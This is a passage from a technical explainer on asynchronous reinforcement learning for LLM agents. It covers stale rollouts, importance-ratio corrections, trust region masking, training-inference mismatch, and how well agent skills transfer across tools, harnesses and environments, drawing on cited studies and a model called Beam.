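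Training GPUs are therefore often idle. PEARL uses them for generation between updates. It also adjusts how many GPUs process input and how many write output. With the same training GPUs and a changing supply of extra GPUs, it processed 6% to 36% more tokens per second than a comparison system that did neither. These experiments limited rollouts to 32,000 tokens, so the gains may differ on much longer tasks. DeepSeek-AI avoids a fixed division of GPUs by having all of them alternate between generation and training.

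### Signs of trouble

An idle trainer usually means too few groups are finishing. Reflection responded by admitting more rollouts, but this works only while the serving machines have spare capacity. In its tests, exceeding that capacity slowed each rollout without increasing total output. If completed rollouts pile up or the average age of the tokens rises, the operator should admit fewer rollouts.

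It helps to record where the rollouts' age comes from. If rollouts finish promptly but wait a long time for the trainer, the buffer is too large. If most of the age comes from differences in duration within groups, a smaller buffer won't help much, and the operator should find out why some attempts at a task take so much longer than others.

The operator should also compare the lengths of the rollouts that reach the trainer with those of all the rollouts started. If 2% of the rollouts started take over an hour but only 0.5% of those reaching the trainer do, then deadlines, faults or scheduling are probably removing the long ones. A sudden increase in failures on one cluster suggests an infrastructure fault, especially if the same tasks still succeed elsewhere.

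Averages can hide other problems. A high cache-hit rate doesn't rule out heavy input processing, so Reflection recommends tracking new input separately from generated text. Its trainer also sometimes ran out of memory on rollouts within the length limit. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and in some rollouts too many tokens went to the same few. Some of these rollouts were repetitive, but one incident followed a change in the task mix and involved no repetition.

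## Updating the model from out-of-date attempts

The policy gradient assumes that the model being updated also produced the rollouts. In asynchronous training, one or more older versions produced them, so some choices appear in the data more or less often than the current model would make them.

### How old data biases the update

Suppose at one point in the date repair, the agent can open either the parser or the time zone table and is equally likely to succeed either way. The old version of the model opened the table 20% of the time, while the current version opens it 50% of the time. The rollout is going well, so both choices have an advantage of +1.

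With fresh data, half of the rollouts push the model toward the table and half push it equally hard toward the parser, so the pushes cancel out. With old data, 80% of the pushes favor the parser. If each push has a size of 0.5, the average is

0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3

and the update moves the model back toward the parser, although neither choice is better. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect drift. It pulls the model toward the version that generated the data wherever the agent is doing better than expected, and away from that version wherever it is doing worse.

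Trainers correct for this with an importance ratio:

ratio = probability under the current model / probability when the agent acted

The ratio is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for the table and 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for the parser. Multiplying each push by its ratio gives 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.5 = 0, the same as with fresh data.

### Small differences over 100,000 tokens

The ratio for a whole rollout is the product of the ratios for its tokens. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that weighting each rollout by this product gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. But the product is unusable for long rollouts.

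In the 200-turn repair, the agent writes 100,000 tokens. If the current model gives each token 0.01% more probability than the old model did, the product of the per-token probability ratios is 1.0001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 22,000. If it gives each token 0.01% less, the product is about 0.000045. With differences of 0.1%, the products are roughly 10⁴³ and 10⁻⁴³.

Real differences go in both directions and partly cancel out, but not enough to keep a rollout's ratio near 1. During Beam's training, Reflection measured a median KL divergence of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ nats per token. This is the average amount by which a token's log-probability was lower in the trainer than when the agent wrote the token. Over 100,000 tokens, the average log-ratio would be −22, so a typical rollout would have a ratio of e⁻²², or about 3 in 10 billion. Because the ratios have to average 1, a few extremely rare rollouts would have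 enormous ratios, and any such rollout would dominate its batch.

Shorter products are manageable. For a single turn of 500 tokens, the average log-ratio would be −0.11. If the differences are independent and roughly normal, about two thirds of turns would have ratios between 0.56 and 1.4. Most of the systems described here use ratios for single tokens, which are usually much closer to 1.

### What token-by-token correction gives up

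Weighting each token by its own ratio corrects for changes in what the agent does in a situation, but not for changes in how often it gets into that situation. Suppose that in an old attempt, the model misread the user's complaint at turn 6 and spent the next 194 turns working on the wrong file. The current model rarely makes that mistake, but the tokens in those turns may still have ratios close to 1 and count in full. The reward also reflects how the old model finished the task. If the old model often got the last edit wrong and the current one doesn't, good early moves get less credit than they now deserve.

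Han and Hu show that the token-level method gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of an approximate objective. The approximation is good only while the model being updated behaves similarly to the version that generated the attempts.

A single token's ratio can also be extreme, so trainers cap it or ignore tokens whose ratios fall outside a permitted range. Both methods reduce noise but add bias (*Beyond Precision*, 2026). In the example above, restricting ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2 changes 2.5 to 1.2 and 0.625 to 0.8. The average push is then −0.2, so two thirds of the original bias comes back. Han and Hu find that GRPO's group baseline doesn't remove this kind of bias when the trainer limits token ratios. Score centering removes it by subtracting the average push at each point in the rollout.

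The ratio is also a crude measure of how much the model has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, the ratio is 10, though the model's behavior has barely changed. A fall from 99% to 80% matters far more, but its ratio of 0.81 is within the permitted range. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses which tokens to ignore by estimating how far the probabilities have moved.

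### Trust Region Masking

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026) studies the gap between the improvement that the approximate objective predicts and the improvement that the model actually makes. The classical bound on this gap grows with the square of the rollout's length, because at every token it allows for changes that may have built up over all the earlier tokens. A rollout of T tokens has about T²/2 pairs of a token and an earlier one.

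They derive bounds that grow more slowly. Let δ be the largest KL divergence at any token that the agent could reach, and D the expected total over a rollout. The table uses their example values, δ = 0.0001 and D = 0.01, and extends the calculation to 100,000 tokens with the same values:

| Bound | Formula | 4,096 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T(T − 1)δ | 1,677 | 1,000,000 |
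| Pinsker-Marginal | (4/3)T^(3/2)δ, growing more slowly once T exceeds 2/δ | 35 | 2,640 |
| Mixed | 2T√(δD) | 8.2 | 200 |

Another version of the mixed bound, using a different measure of divergence, lowers the limit on the error from 8.2 to 4.1. Rewards in this analysis never exceed 1, so even the lower limit gives little practical assurance. The example values are also optimistic for agents, since Beam's typical divergence per token was more than twice the maximum assumed here.

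The bounds depend on the worst token, which the usual PPO clip doesn't control. PPO ignores a token with a positive advantage once its ratio is too high, and a token with a negative advantage once its ratio is too low. It puts no limit on a high ratio when the advantage is negative. If a numerical fault raises a token's probability from 0.001 during generation to 0.9 in the trainer, its ratio is 900, and in a failed rollout that one token can produce a huge, mistaken update.

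Trust Region Masking instead drops the whole rollout if any token exceeds the limit:

keep the rollout only if maxₜ KLₜ ≤ δ

The trainer still divides the update by the full number of rollouts, so dropping some of them doesn't increase the weight of the others.

Li, Liu and colleagues tested the rule on mathematics problems with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training was unstable with PPO clipping but stable with a limit of 0.05 on the worst token, or of 0.001 on the average token. Looser limits of 0.1 and 0.002 each failed alone but worked together, probably because the first catches outliers and the second catches gradual drift. This is evidence that the filter is useful, but it doesn't show that the theory explains why, since a limit of 0.05 is 500 times the δ in the table.

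The formal guarantee also requires every situation the agent could reach to be within the limit, including those that never came up in the sampled rollouts. The bound therefore applies only when the rule would reject nothing. The paper acknowledges this, and presents masking as a way to test the assumption and keep destructive rollouts out of the update. It recommends watching for an acceptance rate below 70%.

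For long tasks, the main drawback of this rule is that longer rollouts are more likely to break it. If one token in 100,000 exceeds the limit on average, the trainer rejects 4% of rollouts with 4,096 tokens and 63% of those with 100,000. Some proposed versions of the rule adjust for length. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a less wasteful rule that drops individual tokens instead of whole rollouts, and becomes stricter when the earlier part of the rollout has used up a divergence budget.

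### Mismatch without stale weights

The trainer and the program that generates rollouts can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they have the same weights. Beam's training had three sources of mismatch: weight updates, truncated sampling, and numerical differences that can also change which experts process a token.

Truncated sampling excludes unlikely tokens. Over 100,000 tokens, an agent that samples from its full distribution draws up to 1,000 tokens from the least likely 1%, and one of them can break a tool call or derail the reasoning. Reflection therefore used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together have 99% of the probability, then scales their probabilities up to total 100%. This can raise a token's probability from 49.5% to 50%. If the trainer ignored this change, it would compute a ratio of 0.99 even though the weights were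 identical. Reflection recorded the allowed tokens at each step and had the trainer rescale its probabilities over the same set.

Numerical differences arise because generation and training use separate software, each optimized for its own job. The two programs can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Beam, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts and sharply change its probability. Reflection recorded the experts chosen during generation and reused them in the trainer, a technique called routing replay. It also ran the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision in both programs.

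After these corrections, the divergence was 0.87 × 10⁻⁴ nats per token just after a restart, when the current weights had generated the data. During normal asynchronous training, with tokens five versions old on average, it was 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. If the sources add up, about 60% of the usual divergence came from stale weights and 40% from mismatch that the corrections didn't remove. Even at the lower divergence measured after a restart, a typical 100,000-token rollout would have a ratio of about 0.0002, so eliminating staleness would not make whole-rollout ratios practical.

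*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the two effects by splitting each token's ratio:

ratio = (trainer, current weights / trainer, old weights) × (trainer, old weights / generator, old weights)

The first factor measures how far the weights have moved, and the second measures the disagreement between the programs. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) points out that standard PPO clipping, which acts on the first factor, doesn't fix the second.

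The split requires running the trainer with the old weights. Eleven versions of the model contributed to the 200-turn repair, so the trainer would have to keep all eleven. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes an approach that doesn't need the old weights. It compares each token's probability under the current trainer with the probability recorded during generation, and ignores tokens for which the ratio of the two is too high or too low. Upstage prefers token-level ratios because tokens in the same rollout can come from different versions of the model.

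### Time spent generating and time spent waiting

A rollout becomes stale in two stages, as Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, explain:

average token age = updates from writing a token to the end of the rollout, averaged over tokens + updates from the end of the rollout to training

In the 200-turn repair, updates arrive after 10 minutes and then every 20 minutes. When the agent finishes, the first tokens are ten versions old and the last ones are current, so the average age is five versions. A trainer that uses the rollout immediately adds no waiting time.

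The fastest attempts in a group can supply the oldest data, because they wait for the slowest one to finish. Suppose another attempt in the same group starts at the same moment as the 200-minute attempt and finishes in 12 minutes. Its tokens are less than one version old on average when it ends, but it then waits more than three hours for the slow attempt, during which nine more updates take place. When training begins, its tokens are almost ten versions old on average, compared with five for the 200-minute attempt.

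This explains why differences within groups were the largest part of Beam's staleness. The other parts Reflection measured were differences within a rollout, differences between groups for the same task, and the delay before training.

Li, Ling and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that allowing older data slowed early learning, most of all when the data could be up to eight versions old. Their method, PACE, discards a share of the finished rollouts when too many are queued. If 1,000 are waiting and the target is 600, it aims to discard 40%.

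PACE discards attempts partly based on their age, but it gives generation time less weight if the updated model still assigns similar probabilities to the text already written. A long attempt therefore isn't penalized just for spanning many versions of the model. PACE matched the performance of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time, and scored 18.7% higher than unfiltered asynchronous training after the same running time. Most of these tests used single-turn mathematics, where attempts are far shorter than in software repair.

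### Training on one rollout at a time

Single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), which Hou and colleagues published in July 2026, attempts each task once instead of in groups, so the 12-minute attempt can go to the trainer while its tokens are less than one version old. The 200-minute attempt's tokens are still five versions old on average, because they age while the attempt is being generated. SAO also suits tasks that can't be repeated from the same starting point.

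Much of the method deals with training the value model that replaces the group baseline, because poor predictions make every update noisy. Hou and colleagues pretrained the value model on a large amount of data, then updated it twice for each agent update. They froze its attention layers, which had caused unstable updates. They also skipped over tool outputs by comparing the predicted reward at the end of one action with the prediction at the start of the next, so the value model didn't have to judge text the agent hadn't written.

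SAO also ignores any token whose ratio is outside a fixed range (0.2 to 4 for coding), whatever the sign of its advantage. This excludes tokens with very high ratios in failed rollouts, which PPO's clip lets through.

Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with Python and to repair software in up to 300 turns. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-bench Verified |
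|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 80.4 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO with standard clipping | 84.2 | 54.8 | not reported |
| GRPO with two-sided masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 29.8 |

Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, and its scores are from before the collapse. SAO remained stable for about 1,000 updates. On mathematics, most of the improvement came from masking, which also works with groups. Replacing groups added about four points, an advantage that appeared only after roughly 400 updates.

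Some of those extra points may come from training on a wider variety of tasks in each update, rather than from fresher data. Both methods used 128 rollouts per update, but GRPO's covered 16 tasks and SAO's covered 128. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the value model. Replacing it with the average of the last eight rewards for each task lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 to 79.8%, slightly below the score before RL. Updating the value model once instead of twice gave 95.0%, and training its attention layers gave 90.6%. Predicting one value per turn also worked worse than predicting one per token.

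SAO was later used in the agentic training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, so it is practical at large scale. However, the controlled comparisons used only one model size, and the 2.8-point gain on software repair amounts to about 14 more solved tasks out of the benchmark's 500.

### When to insist on fresh data

Strictly on-policy training, as in CANOPY, uses each batch for one update and then discards it. This is practical when rollouts are short or the run needs few updates. If the slowest rollout takes ten minutes and each update takes five, 90 updates finish in less than a day. With six-hour rollouts and hundreds of updates, the wait is too long for most developers, so some staleness is unavoidable.

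The safe amount of staleness depends mainly on how far the model has moved since it generated the data, not on how many versions old the data is. Li, Zhou and Lan found that this movement depended on the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. Halving the learning rate therefore allows data to be twice as many updates old for the same movement, but the model also learns less from each update.

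They also tested what happens when the generator never receives new weights. A 0.6-billion-parameter model trained for 40 updates on number puzzles, with these results:

| Training data and correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fresh data | 46.5% |
| Old data, token ratios and centering | 32.0% |
| Old data, token ratios only | 20.9% |
| Old data, centering only | 12.2% |
| Old data, no correction | 0.2% |

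Correction prevented a complete failure but left the model more than 14 points behind. The bias from stale data can also grow, because a biased update moves the model further from the version that generated the data, which makes the next update more biased. Numerical mismatch, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in these experiments, and centering alone corrected it.

A drop in the effective sample size is a useful warning sign. As a fraction of the real sample size, it equals 1 divided by the average squared ratio. If 99 tokens in 100 have a ratio of 0.9 and the other has a ratio of 10.9, the fraction is about half. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below half at update 11, when the average log-ratio was −0.15 per token. The model then moved rapidly away from what fresh data would have produced. Li, Zhou and Lan prevented this by sending new weights to the generator whenever the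 fraction fell below half.

Beam's average log-ratio was almost 700 times closer to zero, which may be why it could tolerate data five versions old. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and training methods differed so much. A developer planning a long run can get more direct evidence by training a small on-policy version on shorter tasks and comparing it with an asynchronous one.

Averages can hide early signs of instability in agent training. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes runs in which extreme ratios became more common in text written after tool calls, while reward, entropy and average divergence looked stable. Limiting what the tools could return suppressed this growth. The controlled experiments were small, but teams can check for the problem with little effort by tracking the 95th percentile of the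 absolute log-ratio separately for tokens written before and after tool calls.

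## Testing whether training carries over to other tools and environments

A stable run with rising rewards can still produce an agent that works well only where it trained. Whether its skills transfer depends on what changes. For an agent trained to repair the date library, there are at least four possibilities:

| What is new | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Another bug in the same library | Tools, harness and environment |
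| Tools | The file editor has a new name or merges with the search tool | The repository and the work to be done |
| Harness | Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces the training harness | The repository and the task |
| Environment | A simulated online store | Only general habits, such as checking results |

These changes often come together, since a new environment usually brings new tools. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks from adding environments. Fixing a thousand more bugs in the date library would give the agent more practice under the same rules, but wouldn't prepare it for different rules.

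### Designing the test

The tester first lists every environment used to train the model, including any in its demonstrations, and reserves others for testing. The starting model and the trained model then attempt the same test tasks with the same harness, turn limit and token budget. Otherwise, a larger budget might explain the gain. The web research agent trained with a rising turn limit scored 6.6 points higher when given 25 extra turns at test time, a larger improvement than many of the transfer gains below.

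A control run helps show whether the training environment caused an improvement on the test tasks. In the control run, a second copy of the starting model trains equally long on something else. If it improves just as much, the first copy's improvement can't be attributed to its particular training environment. The tester should also recheck skills that the starting model already had, and report results for every pair of training and test environments separately, because an average can hide a severe drop in performance on one pair.

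### Training in one environment at a time

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each in one of five environments, then tested them in all five with a 20-turn limit. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items from Minecraft) and BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world).

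Transfer to new tasks in the same environment was strong. Training the 7B model on only the easier WebShop tasks raised its score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Transfer to new environments was much weaker, as the 7B model's scores show:

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.59 | 31.19 | 33.63 | 26.56 | 67.00 |
| WebShop | 86.50 | 33.28 | 40.75 | 24.13 | 79.21 |
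| SearchQA | 47.07 | 46.12 | 35.25 | 16.75 | 80.33 |
| TextCraft | 38.30 | 32.19 | 80.88 | 31.50 | 77.95 |
| ALFWorld | 34.31 | 29.59 | 36.13 | 92.00 | 72.91 |
| BabyAI | 10.25 | 29.41 | 39.25 | 28.13 | 88.79 |

The 7B model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.44 points in others. The 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.32 points. For the 7B model, 15 of the 20 scores in unfamiliar environments improved, but the results depended heavily on the test environment. Training in other environments raised the BabyAI score by 10.6 points on average and lowered the ALFWorld score by 1.4. ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, so an agent that doesn't know the rules gets little feedback.

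The largest gain may have come from better search queries. The untrained model tended to paste the whole shopping request into WebShop's search bar, while the model trained on SearchQA searched for the key details.

The largest loss came from training on BabyAI, which cut the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25. Without this loss, the model's average gain would be 4.6 points instead of 3.4. Xi and colleagues think the agent had come to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every turn. But the 3B model trained on the same lists, and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. Training on BabyAI without the lists would test the explanation directly.

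Training in a second environment caused little forgetting. The 7B model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.50 on TextCraft, slightly more than with TextCraft training alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.50 to 86.32. Skills gained through transfer were more easily lost. Training only on TextCraft raised the WebShop score to 38.30, but further training on BabyAI cut it to 23.0, below the untrained model's score. Tests for forgetting should therefore include skills that improved without direct training.

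### Rich observations and irrelevant detail

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that RL mostly made agents worse in unfamiliar environments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban or SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), using three random seeds per experiment. In one set of experiments, the model first learned from demonstrations in every environment except Sokoban. After RL in any one environment, its success rate fell in the other three.

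They looked for properties of the training environments that might explain the size of the loss. The table shows two of these and the average success rate, in percent, across the three environments not used for RL:

| RL environment | Characters per observation | Turns per attempt | Before RL | After RL | After RL with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 24.8 | 22.5 | not reported |
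| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents keep more of their other skills when the training environment has rich observations and requires more planning. Realism seemed to matter less, since training on Sokoban's abstract puzzles harmed those skills less than training on ALFWorld's household chores. The difference doesn't seem to arise because agents learned less from Sokoban. When the researchers trained a model on Sokoban for longer, until it had gained more than the models trained on ALFWorld or WebShop, it still ranked above them in unfamiliar environments.

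Four environments are too few to establish either cause. The evidence on planning is especially weak. ALFWorld and SciWorld differ by only 1.5 turns, and because the measure counts every failed attempt as 50 turns, it reflects how often the agent failed as well as how much planning a task required.

The evidence on observations is stronger because the researchers changed them directly. In half of the rollouts, they added harmless details, such as a remark that a wall is blue, without changing the task or reward. The last column shows that this recovered almost all of the loss from WebShop training but much less of the loss from ALFWorld training. Adding these details creates little overhead, but too much added text makes the original task hard to learn.

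The demonstrations helped preserve some skills but not others. After RL on WebShop, the ALFWorld success rate fell by 58% in a model without the demonstrations and by 22% in the model with them. On Sokoban, which the demonstrations didn't cover, the model without them improved by 2%, while the model with them got 36% worse.

The two studies found opposite effects for the same pair of environments. ALFWorld training raised the WebShop score by 5.7 points in the 7B Qwen model and lowered it by 7.8 points in the Llama model. The models' earlier training may explain the difference. The Qwen model had not been trained in these environments before, so any of them could teach it basics such as issuing valid actions over several turns. The Llama model had already been trained on WebShop, so it had more WebShop skill to lose. Neither study tested this explanation, so developers should measure transfer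 from their own starting model.

### One tool in many subjects

An agent can also apply a tool it already knows to a new kind of task. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a Python interpreter on mathematics problems only. They then tested the models on three sets of more general questions, covering subjects such as physics, biology and business.

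The untrained 7B model did worse on these questions with the interpreter (38.7% on average) than without it (44.7%). After RL, the model scored 53.2% with the interpreter, a gain of 14.5 points over the untrained model with the interpreter and 8.5 points over the untrained model without it. For the 32B model, these gains were 15.4 and 10.2 points.

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains to general habits of tool use, and one result supports this. The reward had two parts, one of which was for correctly formatted tool calls. Without this two-part reward, the 7B model's score on one of the question sets fell from 73.6% to 60.2%, about the same as the untrained model's score without the tool. But better reasoning could also have contributed, particularly in philosophy, where running code seems less useful. Training another copy on the same mathematics problems without the interpreter would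 help to separate the two explanations. The tests also used questions with short answers, so they provide little evidence about long tasks.

### Renamed tools and changed observations

Developers often train tool-using models on a fixed set of tools without checking whether an equivalent set would work as well, according to *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026). Kim, Choi and colleagues ran one such test in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026). They turned ALFWorld's actions into 13 tools, trained agents to use them, and then tested the agents on two new versions of the tools that did the same things. The first version renamed the tools and their inputs, so that "Go" became "NavigateTo". The second also merged the 13 tools into five, so that moving to a drawer required a tool called "ReceptacleControl" with the action "navigate_to".

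The amount of help the harness gave during training also affected how well agents adapted to other tools. The most basic harness described each tool in one line and showed only the raw observation. Agents trained with it did well on the original tools but far worse on the merged ones. Agents whose harness also listed the usable tools at each turn adapted better. Adding this help only after training worked less well than providing it throughout.

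The list still appeared during the test, with the new tool names, so agents may have used it to see what to call. WebShop provides no such list, which would explain the different result if BabyAI's lists did cause the collapse there. Extra help in training is therefore safest if the agent will still have it when deployed.

Small changes to tools can also cause failures. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) includes tests that change one word in a tool's name and rename the key "args" to "arguments". A model trained by imitation tended to keep calling the old tool, while one trained with RL sometimes switched to the new one.

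These tests need careful scoring. In a case from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), the test added a tool with an abbreviated name and counted it as the correct choice, but the model picked a tool whose full name matched the question. Before counting such a choice as a failure, the tester should check that the tool the model picked can't do the job.

How much information the harness shows can affect transfer as much as what the tools are called. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* compares two views of the same files in 16-step table-editing tasks. The full view shows the contents of every file, while the compact view shows only those needed for the correct next step. With all three random seeds, 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on the compact view completed all 50 test tasks in that view but none in the full view.

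The compact view partly revealed the answer, but that doesn't fully explain why training failed to carry over to the full view. Models trained on a view that simply showed the two newest files completed 38 to 44 tasks in that view and only 2 in the full view. Models trained on a mixture of compact and full views completed 10 of 10 tasks in the compact view and 1 of 10 in the full view. These models learned by imitation, so RL might produce different results. In SciWorld, training on compact observations improved a larger model's choice of actions in both views.

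### From one harness to another

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes three ways an agent can overfit to the harness it was trained in. In a new harness, the agent may produce tool calls that the harness can't parse, misread the history when it appears in a different order, or fail to plan when it is no longer prompted to reflect.

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured this dependence by dividing a harness into five parts: the system prompt, the tool interface, the observations, context management and the workflow. Each part had three versions, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses. They trained on 18, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different parts appeared together in exactly two harnesses.

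They compared this with training in one harness for the same number of updates, using 13,500 office-style tasks. The table shows average success rates across three benchmarks after training with GRPO, in percent:

| Training | 4B model, 18 new combinations | 4B model, Claude Code | 30B model, 18 new combinations | 30B model, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 24.5 | 30.8 | 32.0 |
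| One harness | 31.1 | 28.6 | 39.1 | 35.4 |
| 18 harnesses | 40.9 | 37.2 | 44.4 | 41.2 |

Claude Code is the harder test, since the new combinations reuse parts that the agent had seen in training. Training in one harness raised the 4B model's success rate by 11.8 points in the new combinations but only 4.1 points in Claude Code. Training in 18 harnesses raised it by 12.7 points in Claude Code. This is good evidence that variety helps, because the single-harness run is a control. The size of the benefit is less certain, because with PPO instead of GRPO, variety added only 2.5 points to the 4B model's result in Claude Code.

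How developers use several harnesses also matters. *Harness-S* (2026) uses alternative harnesses to get a learning signal from tasks the agent fails in its main one. On app tasks and software repair, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way did better in two outside harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw, than one trained with GRPO on a fixed mixture of harnesses. It still scored lower in both than in its main harness.

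### Beam's gain in web search

The best large-scale evidence comes from Beam. Reflection tested its checkpoints on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, with the same sampling settings and output limit each time. The score rose from 50.1 when 27% of the RL run was complete to 57.9 at 83%, even though RL had not included any search or browsing tasks by then.

In that period, the model trained first on mathematics, science and competitive programming, then only on software engineering, then on a broader mixture without search. Training on mathematics may have improved its reasoning, or long software tasks may have taught it to keep going and use its context well. The gain might also have come from something any further RL would have improved, such as staying within the token budget. One run can't separate these explanations because the same model went through every phase, and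 the effect of a later phase may depend on the earlier ones.

To separate the effects of the training domains, Reflection could have copied the model 27% of the way through the RL run, trained each copy on a different domain with equal compute, and tested them all on BrowseComp. The whole run cost an estimated $16 million, so training one copy to the 83% mark would have cost about $9 million. Training each copy for a tenth as long would have cost about $900,000 per copy and might still have shown which domain helps most.

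Before RL, the model had already learned from demonstrations in all the training domains, including web search, so RL on other tasks may have strengthened an existing skill. Reflection began measuring BrowseComp only after changing its search system, so the results don't show how the first quarter of the run affected the score.

Beam also showed little sign of forgetting. Software engineering scores held while the model trained on no software engineering tasks for 26% of the run, and science and coding scores didn't fall during the software-only phase that followed. This agrees with the small change in WebShop scores after TextCraft training, although skills that the benchmarks don't cover may have declined.

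### Ways to improve transfer, and their costs

The most direct remedy is to train in more environments. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score in four tool-use categories rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. About half of the total gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. Gains slowed after 500 environments, which fits the warning in *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025) that simply adding more varied environments brings diminishing returns. At $20,000 each, 500 replicas of simple websites would cost $10 million, so variety on this scale probably depends on generating environments automatically.

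Randomizing an existing environment takes much less work. For general tool use, Reflection gave the model an average of 62 tools per task, drawn from a pool of 1,107. With equal probability, the prompt either described every tool in full or offered only three tools, for listing, describing and calling the others. Varying a whole harness takes more engineering. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains that the parts of production harnesses depend on one another, so developers can't easily change one at a time. MiMo's developers instead built small harnesses from interchangeable parts. Randomization can also leave out the change that matters, as the failed mixture of compact and full views shows.

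Developers can train on several environments together or one after another. Xi and colleagues found that the two approaches gave similar results across their five environments, although ALFWorld and SearchQA scores sometimes fell during long sequences. Mixed training requires every environment to be running at once. Sequential training lets a developer add environments later, but the order can affect transfer. Models trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than models trained in the reverse order.

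A developer can also train specialists separately and merge them. Reflection trained one version of Beam for reasoning and agentic work and another for conversation, safety and following instructions. A third model, the student, then attempted tasks from both areas. For each attempt, the system chose a specialist based on the type of task and moved the student's probabilities for every token toward that specialist's, without using a verifier or reward.

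The merged model kept most of both specialists' abilities:

| Benchmark | Agentic specialist | Conversation specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 43.4 | not tested | 40.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77.7 | not tested | 80.1 |
| τ³ Banking (tool use) | not tested | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |

Merging lets separate teams develop and test the specialists, but it requires two RL runs and then a third round of training with 4,096 rollouts per update. Fine-tuning the student on examples from both specialists was a useful start, but the student still didn't match them.

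A merged model might also behave like one specialist or the other depending on superficial cues in the prompt. To check for this, Reflection placed hard reasoning problems inside ordinary conversations. Reasoning didn't get significantly worse, but models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format.

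## Judging whether learned agency is general or narrow

Transfer tests between known environments don't show whether an agent trained on a very wide range of tasks can handle work unlike any of them. An agent with general agency would pursue an unfamiliar goal for a long time, detect its own errors, change its plan when the evidence went against it, and stop at the right point.

Suppose a small museum asks an agent trained on software repair to raise attendance over three months. The agent would have to find out why people visit, notice that its first advertising brought in nobody, try something else, and stop spending when further advertising no longer paid for itself. Software repair requires similar habits, but hidden tests can show whether a repair worked, and the museum has no equivalent.

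Good results on many kinds of work don't establish general agency, because an agent that had learned a thousand separate skills would get the same results. Developers can afford to train agents on many kinds of tasks. In Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion would buy a million environments at $1,000 each, and argues that better environments probably already drove a substantial part of recent progress. If so, rising scores could reflect training on a wider range of tasks as easily as general skill.

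A tester has to know what an agent trained on to judge whether its agency is general or narrow. In controlled transfer studies, where this is known, agents improved much less outside the training environment than inside it, but these studies used small models and few environments. The companies with the strongest agents don't publish their training mixtures.

### The case for varied training

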